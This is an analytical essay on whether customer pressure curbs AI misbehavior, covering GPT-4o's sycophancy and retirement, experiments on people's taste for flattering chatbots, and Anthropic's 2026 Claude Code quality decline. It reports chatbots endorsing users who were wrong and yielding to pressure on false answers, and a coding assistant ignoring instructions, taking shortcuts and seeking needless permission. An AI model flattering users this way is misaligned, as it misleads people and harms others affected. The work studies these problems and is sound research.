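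OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement." Its spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company wants to help users thrive and reach their goals, and that it tracks whether they return because this shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. HH had also done better on that measure. Return visits are a reasonable sign of usefulness for most products, and people surely do abandon a chatbot that wastes their time, but OpenAI can distinguish healthy from unhealthy use only by combining return visits with some other measure of how users are doing, such as the checks for distress that it began after the spring.

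In December 2025, Altman issued a "code red" memo in response to competition from Google. He told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals," which include one-click feedback. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* reports that the memo also said OpenAI should top LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between two answers. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on such feedback and could now benefit from the higher engagement.

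He may have been right, since better tests could allow OpenAI to learn from users' clicks without repeating April's mistake. However, some staff had already warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, and engineers had kept relying on them because GPT-4o was so successful. The memo shows that an embarrassing weekend did not remove the commercial incentive to please users. Complaints had discouraged extreme flattery, but a competitor's progress made users' approval more valuable to OpenAI.

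Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that Reddit sentiment partly recovered after GPT-5.1, mainly because people complained less about what they had lost with GPT-5, while enthusiasm grew little. OpenAI said that feedback about GPT-4o had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. A user who asks a model for warmth knows they are changing its tone, but they can't easily tell whether the setting also makes it agree with false statements. Controlled experiments on flattery can measure that effect better than product figures can.

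### The retirement of GPT-4o

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that its newer models offered what people had liked about GPT-4o, and that only 0.1% of users still chose the old model each day. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI was also removing the model because it had found GPT-4o's potential for harm hard to contain and wanted to move users to safer models.

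The 0.1% figure understates how many people wanted GPT-4o, because only people paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it in a submenu for each new chat. Since September 2025, OpenAI had also been able to switch sensitive conversations to another model, regardless of which one the user had picked. Even so, the group still choosing GPT-4o was small compared with OpenAI's goal in the October memo, which was to gain roughly fifty times as many daily users.

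Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put the group's size at about 100,000 people, while the Journal said it could be hundreds of thousands. At the lower estimate, they paid at least $2 million a month, and OpenAI would have lost that much only if all of them had canceled.

They protested harder than before. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and posting peaked around the retirement. More than 20,000 people signed petitions. Others sent thousands of messages during a live podcast with Altman. GPT-4o was still available through the API, OpenAI's service for programmers, and some users built home-made versions with it.

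OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT anyway on February 13, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. After the first removal, Altman had promised "plenty of notice", according to ITPro, but users got about two weeks. Posting gradually declined after the retirement.

It is unclear how many of the protesters left ChatGPT. Wu found that only 2.32% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives, such as other chatbots or access through the API. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28.18% said there was no adequate substitute. This suggests that many people felt they had no good alternative, but people who had already switched were unlikely to post under a hashtag for saving the model. OpenAI's overall growth did not stall before GPT-4o was retired. According to The Decoder, Altman told staff early in 2026 that ChatGPT was again growing by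 more than 10% a month.

The lawsuits may have mattered more than the protests. A California judge had just combined 13 cases against OpenAI involving suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. The plaintiffs' lawyers say the suits pushed the company to retire GPT-4o, though they have an interest in saying so, and OpenAI publicly gave other reasons. But the Journal reported that OpenAI was privately concerned about containing harm, which fits the lawyers' account better than an explanation based on ordinary customer demand.

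### Whether OpenAI kept its promise to block launches

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception, invented facts, unreliability and a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch. This would apply even when A/B tests looked good and the only evidence against a model was indirect or came from testers' impressions. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle changes.

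The promise directly addresses the mistake behind HH, because it lets the company's testers overrule favorable usage figures. But it covers only new launches, not the withdrawal of a model already in use. OpenAI could therefore keep GG as the default after Altman had called it too flattering, and bring back GPT-4o in August, without breaking the promise.

There is some evidence that OpenAI has followed through on its promise. GPT-5 validated users less than the model it replaced, and the company kept developing it despite the backlash. This shows that OpenAI was willing to release a less flattering model, but its promise is to hold back a model that users like.

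OpenAI's record on announcing changes is less convincing. It said on September 2, 2025, that it would send some sensitive conversations to a different model. On September 27, Turley explained the change more fully in public and confirmed that the switch could happen mid-chat. Users also had little time to prepare when GPT-4o first disappeared in August.

The promise matters most for market pressure when users like a new version, return to it more often and score it well, but a few testers think something is wrong. This is also the hardest part of the promise to check. Customers would never see a version that OpenAI held back, and they might not notice mild flattery in one it released. Outsiders would learn of either decision mainly through the company, its staff or a court case. Court cases are becoming more common, and they can force a company to hand over internal records. *Another Week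 of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026.

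## Experiments on whether people want flattering AI

In April 2025, a flattering version of ChatGPT did well in OpenAI's usage figures, but many users complained about it. Experiments can separate the effect of flattery from that of other changes because researchers randomly assign who gets the flattering version. The results of two large experiments from 2026 seem to conflict. In one, people preferred a chatbot that took their side, and in the other, they slightly disliked one that flattered them more than usual. Both results could be right if people like some flattery but already get as much as they want.

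### Chatbots that take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models endorse what users have done or plan to do. They tested the models on requests for advice, descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was wrong. In all the posts they chose, voters had judged the poster to be wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

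Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to mean percentage points, because the results for the three datasets (48, 51 and 47) average about 49. The rates count only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action, which for the typical model were 885 of 3,027 answers to requests for advice. The figure therefore doesn't mean that chatbots endorse nearly everything.

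Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict from Reddit and read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The table shows the effect of the endorsing version relative to the disapproving one, in points on a seven-point scale.

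| Outcome | Imagined conflict, varying tone | Imagined conflict, labeled human or AI | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
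| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

For real conflicts, endorsing replies made people about 10% less willing to repair the relationship and 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one. The replies influenced people even when they knew an AI had written them, although they rated an AI adviser lower than a human one.

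Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because it encourages people to adopt and keep using their products. They think market forces alone are unlikely to fix the problem, and suggest that regulators require tests of models' behavior before release.

The experiments support only part of this argument. Participants stated an intention after a single conversation, which is much weaker evidence than a renewed subscription. The experiments also compared the flattering chatbot with one that told participants they were wrong. They included no neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. They therefore did not test the choice a developer faces when deciding whether to make an already agreeable chatbot more agreeable.

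### A choice between ordinary and extra flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested that choice with 1,510 Americans. Each person made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest or how much money to give a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Then, depending on random assignment, they decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot for up to four minutes, or talked to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots used either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2.

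The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of its arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more flattering version.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and chose whether to have the same one or a different one in a future conversation. For a randomly selected 1% of participants, the researchers applied one of these choices to the last conversation, either keeping the same model and instructions or changing both. Participants knew that a choice might count, so they had a reason to answer honestly, although it would affect only a few minutes of conversation.

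| Outcome | Effect of extra flattery | Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, out of 5 | −0.06 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, out of 5 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Chose the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points | +5.6 percentage points |

About 65% of choices were for the same chatbot. The 1.5-point fall could be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3 points to almost no change, so extra flattery is unlikely to have made the chatbot noticeably more popular. Using the newer model had an effect nearly four times as large in the opposite direction. This fits the card data, in which people seemed to switch mainly for more capable models.

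Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and reduced errors on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. Extra flattery mostly removed the moderating effect, which made the advice less useful as a check on people's first thoughts.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models. All of them favored the user's side, though less strongly than the extra-flattering version, and this tendency showed no clear increase after 2024. The researchers suggest that existing models may already be close to the "bliss point," the amount of validation users like best.

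### Why both results can be true

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann added flattery to a chatbot that already flattered users a lot. Both results make sense if people's approval rises with flattery up to a point and then flattens or falls.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a wider range of flattery in a single experiment. They had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy first while staying respectful. The default version had no instructions about flattery. Of the other two, one was told to flatter mildly and the other strongly. In a separate test, they repeatedly pressed each version to accept wrong answers.

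| Version | Correct after pressure | Satisfaction compared with objective | Respect compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.64 | +0.78 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | +0.47 | +0.71 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | +0.52 | +0.81 |

The last two columns are in points on a five-point scale. People liked every other version better than the objective one, but they didn't like the version with extra flattery detectably more than the default. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed modest differences. It also can't show whether people disliked the objective chatbot's disagreement or its manner.

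People's preference for flattery depends on the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal situation with three unlabeled chatbots and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, over a neutral one and a challenging one. But the researchers had used a second AI step to remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's answers, which made it less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot.

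How much people want flattery may also depend on the subject. A person has less pride at stake in an investment decision than in a quarrel with a friend, and may want more reassurance about the quarrel. None of these experiments asked people with a personal conflict to choose between an ordinary chatbot and a more flattering one, so Conlon and Schwardmann's result may not apply to the conversations where flattery does the most harm.

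### How much flattery a developer would choose

A simple formula shows what these results imply for a developer that cares only about users' approval. Let s be the amount of flattery and s* the amount users like best. Suppose approval is

A − b(s − s*)²,

where A is the highest possible approval and b measures how quickly it falls on either side. A blunt chatbot's developer can gain approval by adding flattery, as Cheng and colleagues' results suggest. Once flattery reaches s*, adding more loses approval, which fits Conlon and Schwardmann's results. The April 2025 update may have gone past that point for many users.

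The formula also implies that a small reduction from s* lowers satisfaction very little. Naveed and Fain found a 0.64-point gap in satisfaction between the default and objective versions. If the default is at s*, moving a quarter of the way toward the objective version would lower satisfaction by only a sixteenth of that gap, or 0.04 points. A developer that values honesty could therefore make its chatbot somewhat less flattering without losing many users. But a developer that seeks only approval has no reason to do so, and the loss in satisfaction grows quickly with larger reductions.

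Developers might also be able to keep the pleasant part of flattery while removing some of the harm, by building chatbots that encourage users but still raise the best arguments against their views. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* that validation made political conversations more enjoyable, while one-sided facts made people's views more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that the balance of arguments predicted people's decisions better than flattery did.

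A friendly tone may not satisfy someone who wants to hear that they were right. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on tone, endorsing the user's behavior significantly increased the rated quality of a reply and people's intention to return, but warmer wording didn't significantly increase either.

### Whether people still want it after weeks of use

Companies need customers to keep coming back, so a feature that people like at first but later tire of could be a poor investment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how much the chatbot behaved like a friend, for example by joking, claiming feelings and showing interest in the user. Acting like a friend differs from sycophancy, but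 both can make a chatbot more appealing without making it more useful.

After the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had fallen to 4 points. People liked moderate friendliness best and did not find the friendlier versions more helpful. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term ratings typically used to train AI exaggerate how much people will like friendliness later.

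But people can like a chatbot less and still want it just as much. The friendlier versions made people sadder when conversations ended, and sadness about parting grew over the month. Four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health.

The appeal of flattery may fade more slowly. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people using a sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it. They also became less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people using a neutral chatbot (an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). The difference was small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. The flattered users spent no less time with other people. If the effect on satisfaction is real, users are unlikely to blame the chatbot for it and cancel.

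Feedback on Claude shows a similar gap between immediate approval and later judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations that might distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice in ways that didn't reflect their own values, such as sending a message it wrote and regretting it. But it remained above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

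Users could rate only the answers Claude gave, not the alternatives, and those who leave feedback may not be typical. Still, the pattern suggests that harm lowers approval mainly when users recognize it. A developer that trained a model on these ratings would learn about messages that users regretted, but not about conspiracy theories that they still believed.

### How users detect flattery

Many people do not realize that a chatbot is flattering them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the AI that endorsed them "objective" or "fair," and Rathje and colleagues found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. A chatbot can also mislead people without obvious praise. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked people to discover a hidden rule behind number sequences. An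 ordinary chatbot behaved much like one told to give examples that fitted the user's guess. People who saw random examples of the true rule discovered it nearly five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot.

Some users notice when a chatbot flatters them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analyzed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025 on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. Some users noticed stock phrases, such as praise for every question. Others tested the chatbot with deliberately bad ideas, asked the same question in different ways, or compared its answers with a rival's. Like other checks on a chatbot, these methods take effort and work best on subjects the user already knows.

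The most common responses were workarounds. Around 8% of the discussions concerned custom instructions or prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning. One user had learned to skip the compliments. Another, who relied on ChatGPT for a startup, switched to Grok because it pushed back more readily.

Others kept using AI but restricted what they used it for. One person stopped treating the chatbot as a companion and no longer asked it for recommendations. Such users may keep paying the same flat fee, so people who detect flattery may put less pressure on developers than their complaints suggest.

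Many of the users in the study valued the validation. About 10% of discussions were positive about sycophancy or related behavior and about 9% were negative, according to a word-based estimate. Some people dealing with trauma or isolation said the validation helped them recognize abuse or get through a crisis. The estimates are rough, and Reddit users are not typical customers, but the results show why a developer can't treat every agreeable answer as a fault.

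### Whether flattery that people like is misbehavior

Whether flattery counts as misbehavior depends partly on what the user wanted. An AI that comforts a user who asked for comfort after a breakup has done what they wanted. But if the user asks whether they treated their partner unfairly, they want an assessment, and an automatic "no" doesn't provide one, even if they enjoy hearing it.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, defining sycophancy as agreement in cases that call for correction, qualification or resistance. By this definition, a chatbot can support a correct claim or respect a genuine preference without being sycophantic.

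Researchers from Meta examined three datasets of people's choices between two AI answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, though in many pairs the answers were equally agreeable. The datasets differed more when a user had made a mistaken claim about morality or relationships. In those cases, people in Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer, chose the more agreeable answer more often, by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study people's differing values, people chose it less often, by 2.3 points. The datasets contain different people and conversations, but the contrast suggests that what people seem to want depends partly on who is asked and how.

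A developer can set a stricter standard than its users do. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, a flattering answer is misbehavior even if the user is delighted. But the company may then replace an adult's reasonable choice with its own view of what is good for them. A fairer test is whether the user would still want the answer if they knew how it had been slanted. Reddit users who knowingly seek encouragement may still want it, while people who mistake automatic agreement for an objective opinion probably would not.

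Even an informed user's approval can't show that a reply is acceptable when it affects someone else. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who had read an endorsing reply were less likely to apologize to the other person in a conflict, and the harm to that person is an externality.

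## The Claude Code quality decline of spring 2026

Many people like being flattered, which weakens market pressure against it, but nobody likes a coding assistant that forgets what it is doing. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that worsened Claude Code, its assistant for programmers. Expert users complained in public for weeks before the company explained what had gone wrong. Customer pressure should work unusually well here, because programmers can test the code by running it and can switch to a strong rival. Anthropic fixed the faults, but its revenue more than doubled that quarter, and the public figures show little sign that customers punished it.

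### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic launched Claude Code in early 2025. It works from a programmer's command line, where it reads and edits files and runs code by itself. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as one of the company's most popular and fastest-growing products.

The model behind Claude Code reasons in text and generally does better when it reasons longer. A setting called effort controls how long it reasons. When Anthropic added Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high, and some users complained that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which in its own tests had made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks.

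Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, according to Anthropic's April 23 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company added a startup notice and a visible effort selector so that people could switch back to high effort, but most kept the medium setting. Some may have liked the speed, while others probably never thought about the setting. If Anthropic had judged the change only by how many people reversed it, it would have concluded that users were content. It gave more weight to the complaints and restored high effort on April 7.

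The second change involved the cache, a temporary store of text the model has already processed. The cache makes replies faster and cheaper, but it expires when a user leaves a session idle. On March 26, engineers tried to cut the cost of resuming a session after an hour's break by deleting the model's old reasoning once, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. Claude Code kept working with less and less record of its reasons, so it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits early. Engineers fixed the bug on April 10.

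The third change was a length limit on Opus 4.7, a wordier model that Anthropic released on April 16. The company instructed it to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final answer. Broader tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

| Change | Start | End | Days in force |
|---|---|---|---|
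| Medium effort by default | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| Limits on answer length | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the problems

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems customers described. Because each change affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like a vague general decline, which was hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

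The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and daily use by staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, and many employees were using a different version of Claude Code from the public one. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. When they later asked Opus 4.7 to review the faulty code, with enough of the surrounding code for context, it found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not.

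Engineers had tested the length limits for several weeks, and their evaluations showed no decline. Small declines are hard to detect. If a change lowers a coding assistant's success rate from 70% of tasks to 67%, detecting the difference takes about 3,800 attempts with each version, by the statistical rule applied earlier to churn. A company can automate that many attempts, but they will reveal the decline only if the company chooses tasks that the change affects. A programmer who assigns 20 tasks a day would need more than six months with each version.

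### Complaints backed by data

Stella Laurenzo, a senior AI director at the chipmaker AMD, had better evidence than most customers. She analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session logs, which recorded 234,760 actions such as reading or editing a file, and posted the results on the code-sharing site GitHub. She found that between late February and early March, Claude Code went from reading several files before changing anything to editing much sooner. It made more mistakes and needed more correction. It also more often stopped early, avoided responsibility and asked for unnecessary permission.

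Laurenzo called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks." LongPort reported that her team had switched to another provider, so she used both voice and exit.

Some of her findings remain in dispute. She linked the decline to shallower reasoning, but Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, thought she had misread some of the data. Posting on Hacker News as bcherny, he said that Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's reasoning because most people didn't look at it, and that this had not changed the reasoning. The decline she measured also began before March 4, so the three changes cannot explain all of it. Cherny said that in early February Opus 4.6 had begun setting its own amount of reasoning, which may explain some of the rest. Still, the symptoms she reported closely match the causes Anthropic later found, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality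 Complaints*.

Other experts reported similar trouble. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote that Claude Code was sloppy, ignored instructions and repeated mistakes even though he had set effort to the maximum. The lower default effort could not have caused this, but the caching bug might have. Dave Kennedy, who runs the cybersecurity firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Anthropic's figure of 3% is far smaller, but it covers only the length limits, on a single evaluation.

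### Anthropic's explanation and compensation

Anthropic's first replies addressed only the changes it had made on purpose. Cherny said Anthropic had lowered the default effort because users thought Claude was consuming too much text per task, and that it had notified them in a pop-up. This was a reasonable defense of that change, but it did not help people whose sessions were losing Claude's reasoning. Some said they felt "gaslit," as Nolan reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (2026), and several said they had canceled.

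LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) quotes Kris Kang, a product head at the software company JetBrains. Kang said that when a provider doesn't announce changes, developers have to guess whether a problem comes from their own code, their prompt, the model or another tool. Those who blame themselves, as the chatbot user Lila did, are unlikely to complain.

In its April 23 postmortem, Anthropic promised to have more employees use the public version of Claude Code, to run a broad set of tests whenever it changed the standing instructions, and to roll out gradually any change that might make the model less intelligent. It said that users who had used the feedback command or posted reproducible examples had made the fixes possible.

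The same day, Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers. The reset restored some of the usage that the caching bug had wasted, but it did not help people who had already canceled.

Many users suspected that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Claude Code to save computing power. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, and it had recently suffered outages and tightened limits at peak hours. But it insisted that it never intentionally degrades its models. The suspicion is most plausible for the effort setting, because a subscriber on a flat fee costs less to serve when the model reasons less. The caching bug seems accidental, because it made Anthropic process the same text again, which probably raised the company's costs.

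### The September 2025 postmortem

Anthropic had a similar problem seven months earlier. Three infrastructure bugs intermittently worsened Claude's answers, one of them from August 5 to September 4, 2025, according to Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). Anthropic's servers sent some requests to the wrong machines, produced odd characters or broken code, and chose worse outputs more often than they should have, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Users complained then too, and the problems at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

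*Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's incident log, records that the company published its explanation on September 17, 2025, which was 43 days after the first bug appeared. In 2026, Anthropic published its explanation 50 days after the first change.

The 2026 faults were different from those of 2025, as they were in Claude Code's settings, software and instructions rather than the company's servers. But the company had admitted in 2025 that it took too long to notice the problems, and was changing its processes to prevent similar disruptions. Customers still noticed the next decline before the company's tests detected it. The earlier complaints, and what Willison, in *Anthropic*, called a notable hit to the company's reputation, had not been enough to prevent this.

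### Whether customers left

OpenAI's competing tool, Codex, grew quickly during the complaints. It had three million weekly users on April 8, up from two million just under a month earlier, according to Business Today (2026). OpenAI reported four million active users on April 23, the day of Anthropic's postmortem, and more than five million on June 2, in *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Codex therefore gained about a million users in the 15 days before the postmortem, and may have taken up to 40 days to gain the next million.

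That timing is weak evidence of an influx of frustrated Claude Code users. The figures are rounded, and OpenAI reset its usage limits on April 8, which encouraged people to use Codex more. The figures also don't show where the new users came from or whether they stopped using Claude Code.

Claude Code was growing as well. Its annualized revenue (current revenue projected over a full year) passed $6 billion at the end of March and $10 billion at the end of April, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). It therefore grew by roughly two thirds in April, when the backlash peaked, and was over $14 billion by June.

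Business payments followed a similar pattern. Ramp, an expense-management company, tracks which AI providers its customers pay. Its *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that in April the share paying Anthropic rose by 3.8 (apparently percentage points) to 34.4%, while OpenAI's share fell by 2.9 to 32.3%. This put Anthropic ahead for the first time. But Ramp counts a company as an Anthropic customer whether one employee or a thousand use Claude, so the index would not change if a team like Laurenzo's left and the employer kept paying for other employees.

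Anthropic's securities filing covers the whole company. The growth rates below come from Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), and the first-quarter revenue from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | – |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | 144% |
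| July–September | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Anthropic kept growing despite the decline in quality. Its revenue might have grown faster without the decline, but the filing cannot show by how much.

Losing a tenth of subscribers would be a severe punishment for most companies, but nobody outside Anthropic could have detected such a loss from these revenue figures. Subscriptions made up 21% of revenue over the first nine months of the year, and customers who pay by use provided the rest. Suppose the split was the same in the second quarter, and that a tenth of subscribers had quit over the faults just before the quarter began. Had they stayed, revenue would have grown by about 150% instead of 144%.

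Demand was rising so fast that departures were hard to notice. Companies had moved to Claude Code in large numbers between late 2025 and early 2026, according to The Information. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much in total. If one of them had planned to spend nine times as much but moved a third of that work to Codex, it would still have spent six times as much with Anthropic as the year before.

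Prices and usage limits were changing too. Anthropic had moved business customers toward paying by use, which one analyst thought could triple costs for the heaviest users. In April it tested a version of its $20 plan without Claude Code on about 2% of new sign-ups. Higher prices can drive away some customers while raising revenue from those who stay, so neither cancellations nor revenue from these weeks can be attributed to quality alone. Many customers never encountered the faults because they built their own products on Anthropic's API, which the three changes did not affect.

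Anthropic could make a much better estimate from its own records. The caching bug affected only people who returned to idle sessions, so the company could compare their later spending with that of similar users who did not. Its postmortem gives no figures on cancellations or spending.

### The slowdown that came later

Customers may have punished Anthropic months later, since businesses need time to test a rival and change how their staff work. Anthropic added $5.4 billion in revenue in the third quarter, down from $6.8 billion in the second. The tracking firm TickerTrends estimated that Claude Code grew by 5.2% in the four weeks to August 10, while Codex grew by 20.8%.

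In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. He writes that people disliked Opus 4.7 and two later models, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If so, customers were responding to quality, but mostly to that of newer models. 虎嗅网 suggests that Claude Code may also have been running out of customers who were easy to win over. Price cuts and discounts explain little of the slowdown. They reduced revenue by about $600 million, and without them revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%.

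Codex gained users much faster after a new model came out than it had during the spring complaints. On July 9, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and also merged Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app, which made it easier to find. Within days, the combined weekly users of Codex and a related product, ChatGPT Work, rose from six million to eight million, according to 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. As in the card data, a more capable model seems to have attracted more people than a rival's faults drove away.

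Anthropic extended a promotional price for its Fable 5 model and raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% within hours of OpenAI announcing seven million users. Raising a limit is much easier than tracing a bug, so the two response times aren't directly comparable. But OpenAI's growth prompted Anthropic to offer cheaper and more plentiful use, which doesn't make the product better behaved.

### Why forceful complaints still took weeks

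Claude Code's customers had advantages that few chatbot users have. They could see when a program failed, and some could analyze months of logs. They also had a close substitute in OpenAI's Codex, and OpenAI was willing to publicize Anthropic's troubles. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI engineers openly mocked Anthropic over confusion about Claude Code's pricing. Anthropic was also preparing to go public and had built its reputation on being more transparent than its competitors.

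Many of Anthropic's business customers could also put pressure on it without canceling. They paid by use rather than a flat fee, so Anthropic lost revenue as soon as they gave Claude less work. According to Sacra, businesses often pay both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them as new models appear. Those businesses can move work away from Claude without signing a new contract.

But these advantages didn't help much with diagnosis. Some users always think a model has become worse, and an engineer can't tell from "Claude seems dumber" which change to reverse. Hirschman expected managers to learn more from complaints than from departures, but here they learned most from complaints that described a reproducible problem, which take skill and time to write. Anthropic also hid the model's reasoning by default, which removed evidence that could have helped experts identify the problem.

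The length limits lasted only four days, partly because engineers were already investigating other complaints. They removed lines from the instructions one at a time, ran a broader set of tests, and found that the limits were lowering quality. If Anthropic had introduced the limits when there were fewer complaints to investigate, the 3% decline might have lasted much longer.

### Whether users would notice less visible misbehavior

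The decline was mostly a loss of capability. The model reasoned less, or lost its earlier reasoning, and so did worse work. Some of the symptoms were also misbehavior, such as ignoring instructions and taking inappropriate shortcuts, but programmers noticed these because they spoiled the work. The backlash therefore shows how customers react when a tool visibly stops doing its job, but it is weaker evidence that they would react to a tool that does the job and misleads them about it.

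Security flaws are a useful comparison because a program with a security hole usually runs normally. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with about 30% for OpenAI's models. The older Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 had done almost as badly, at 51% and 50%, although Nolan presents the Opus 4.7 result as a sign that Claude Code had declined. If Veracode is right, Claude models had long produced less secure code than their main rival, and programmers had adopted Claude Code in large numbers anyway. Veracode sells tools for finding such flaws, and writing insecure code is usually a lack of skill, not misbehavior. Still, Claude Code's popularity despite flaws that are hard to notice fits the credence-good argument.

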